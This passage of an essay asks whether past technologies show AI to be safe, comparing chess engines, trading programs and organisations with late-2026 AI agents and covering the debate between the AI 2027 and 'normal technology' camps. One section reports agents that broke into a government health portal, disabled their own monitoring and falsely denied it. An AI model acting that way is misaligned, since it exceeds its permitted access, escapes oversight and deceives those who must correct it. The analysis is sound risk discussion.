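Several readers defended Chiang in the comments. One pointed out that the article was about the dangers of capitalism and didn't depend on AI being harmless. Another said that a bad argument against AI risk could still have a true conclusion, and that Alexander had offered no direct evidence for the risk. A third thought that worries about capitalism and AI belonged together, because profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build a dangerous AI. These are fair points, but they don't answer Alexander's main objection that AI's similarity to companies doesn't show it is safe.

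Arbital uses the name "precedented therefore harmless" for the fallacy of inferring that AI is harmless because it has precedents. The same reasoning would show that an exploding star is harmless because people have plenty of experience with hot objects, even though the star is much hotter. Arbital also warns against "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the group of past cases that suits its conclusion. For example, one person compares AI to earlier new technologies, most of which society absorbed, while another compares it to the arrival of a more capable species, which often went badly for the less capable ones.

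A precedent supports a prediction about AI to the extent that the cause of the old outcome is also at work in the new case. At Wells Fargo, rewards for what the bank could count drew effort away from what it couldn't. That can happen with anything that adjusts its behaviour to rewards, so the case is good evidence about AI systems trained with rewards. Chess engines stayed under control largely because they could choose only legal moves. An AI agent with access to a computer has no such restriction, so the good record of chess engines is weak evidence that the agent will stay under control, even if the two are similar in other ways.

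### The precedents that people survived

The record of past technologies cannot include one that wiped out humanity, because nobody would have survived to record it.

Suppose that each new kind of superhuman system has a chance *q* of destroying civilisation. The chance of surviving three of them is

P(three survivals) = (1 − *q*)³

The chance of surviving all three is about 73% if *q* is 10%, and 12.5% if *q* is 50%. An observer on another planet who saw us survive would have good reason to favour the lower value of *q*, which makes the result nearly six times as likely. But people on Earth could only ever find a record of survival, whatever *q* was, and philosophers disagree about how far to correct for this. Even with no correction, three cases prove little, because we would still survive all three about one time in twenty if *q* were 63%.

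This kind of selection hardly affects the chess and trading cases, because a chess engine or a falling share price could never have killed everyone. Selection by writers matters more. Those who want to reassure people tend to choose cases that ended well and judge them from the survivors' side. For example, the East India Company looks like a problem that Parliament eventually solved only if the account leaves out the people who starved in Bengal.

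Writers who want to warn people about AI also choose their precedents. The AI Futures Project compares AI sceptics with people who doubted in early March 2020 that the new coronavirus would spread around the world. Tyler Cowen described two schools at the time. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections, while "base-raters" relied on the fact that most alarming things turn out not to change the world much. The growthers were right. The AI Futures Project expects the objection that it could have picked a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It answers that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if there were none.

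That answer is sound, but it makes the coronavirus more of an illustration than a precedent. People who forecast from base rates are usually right. They went wrong in 2020 because they gave general experience more weight than direct evidence about this virus, which was already spreading fast. We can likewise use past technologies to make a first guess about AI, but we should then give more weight to evidence about AI itself.

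### AI in late 2026 and the three older systems

| Property | Chess engine | Trading program | Large organisation | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One game | One kind of business | Almost all human work | Most kinds of work on a computer, with uneven reliability |
| Speed | Faster than people | Far faster than people | Usually slower than one person | Usually faster than people |
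| Copying | Easy | Easy | Must hire and train people | Easy, given enough computers |
| Dependence on human parts | None while playing | None while trading | Complete | Partial and falling |
| Ability to improve itself | Some, in training | Little in most cases | Slow reform | Substantial help with AI research |
| Range of action | Legal moves | Orders in a market | Almost anything people can do | Almost anything that software can reach |

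Among the older systems, only organisations could do many different kinds of work. AI can now do many too, though the best measurements come from software work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed half the time on some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

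Unlike most valuable work, these tasks have answers that a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between the two kinds of task. They gave AI agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. METR, however, found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. AI can already do a far wider range of tasks than any chess engine, but succeeding at only half of its long projects would not keep a company in business.

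**Speed and copying.** Trading programs were much faster than today's AI agents, which may take seconds or minutes over a single step. Anyone could copy a chess engine for almost nothing, but a thousand copies could only play a thousand games of chess. Copying matters more when the copies can divide a large project among them. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Together they worked 880,000 hours, as many as 440 people work in a year. An hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of a mathematician's, but no earlier organisation could have assembled a workforce of that size for four days and then dismissed it.

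AI development still depends partly on people. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's measure of model capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI's help.

Samuel's checkers program and Eurisko both improved themselves long before modern machine learning, but only within a task that a person had set up, and neither could design its successor. Today's models help design their successors. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed program ran the experiments, so the test covered only choosing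 and interpreting them.

The evidence doesn't yet show whether such help will accelerate progress. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may be compatible with the October report, because if each advance is harder to find than the last, AI's help could be important and still only keep progress steady.

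Until recently, no program could do much that its designers hadn't provided for. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one agent broke into an Australian government portal for health insurance data, and the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

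People in organisations have broken into other people's records, avoided inspection and lied about it. A chess engine or a trading program couldn't have done any of these things, because its designers gave it no way to.

AI agents can combine strengths that earlier systems had separately. Organisations could handle many kinds of task and act in many ways, while programs were fast, easy to copy and ran without people. A company that owned fast programs had all of these strengths, but not in the same activity. Knight Capital's router placed orders in thousandths of a second but could do nothing else, and the company's staff, who could do many things, needed 45 minutes to stop it. An AI agent can be both fast and versatile, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

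An AI agent that is both fast and versatile weakens two protections that people relied on with earlier systems. They could trust fast programs because the programs could do so little, and they could restrain versatile organisations because these were slow and full of people who might object. A defender of continuity can answer that every invention combines old properties in a new way. A smartphone is a telephone, a camera and a map, and society absorbed it without a catastrophe. This example shows that a new combination isn't dangerous just because it is new, but people hadn't relied on keeping telephones, cameras and maps separate for safety.

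### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of the disagreement over whether AI is unprecedented is about the word "normal". In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compared AI to electricity. Without disputing the forecast, the political scientist Yascha Mounk replied that change on that scale "still feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that even if AI arrived gradually, it might lead to a major public debate about whether machines are conscious and should have legal rights, which no earlier technology did. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in an ideal world "AI as Technology" would have been a better title than "AI as Normal Technology". They kept "normal" to show that they oppose writers who treat AI as an exception to everything.

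The label "normal technology" still matters because it influences what people think they should do. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats the label as rhetoric. People may hear "normal" as advice to carry on as before, although Narayanan and Kapoor call for large changes to institutions.

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI is a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people do at least as well, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if such systems arrived and came into use within the next decade, things would not be normal at all. Both sides could therefore accept the same definition of "normal" and still disagree about when it will stop applying to AI. Three *AI 2027* authors gave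 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their middle estimates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

All five predicted that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction is already in doubt, because OpenAI's agents solved the fluid-flow problem ten months after the statement appeared. Mathematics may not count as science in the sense they meant, but even people known for expecting fast progress seem to have underestimated it.

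| Question | Kind of disagreement | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI research done by AI speed up progress sharply? | Fact | Whether capability rises faster as people contribute less |
| How quickly are people adopting AI? | Fact, but partly about what counts as use | Surveys of what people use it for, and how often |
| Can AI far surpass trained people at forecasting or persuasion? | Fact | Contests against people who have good tools |
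| Will outside controls hold against much more capable AI? | Fact | Tests on stronger models, though a failure could come too late to help |
| Is change on the scale of electricity "normal"? | Word | An agreed definition |
| Is a language model an "agent"? | Mostly word | A description of what a particular system can do |
| How much should society spend on a danger of unknown size? | Judgement | Nothing that anyone can simply measure |

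Even factual questions, such as how widely AI has been adopted, can be hard to settle. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. These figures may both be accurate, since the surveys asked different questions. A better survey could narrow the gap, but it wouldn't show how often the chatbot changed what a doctor did. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that, almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on a given day.

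The camps' largest policy disagreement is in the last row of the table. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project now wants an international agreement to slow the arrival of superintelligence, so that it takes perhaps a decade instead of a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think such drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society more resilient to whatever harm occurs. The two sides fear different mistakes, and more accurate forecasts would help them only if they arrived before the policy decision.

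Until then, they agree on more than their titles suggest. The joint statement says people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and no current AI should have autonomous control of critical systems.
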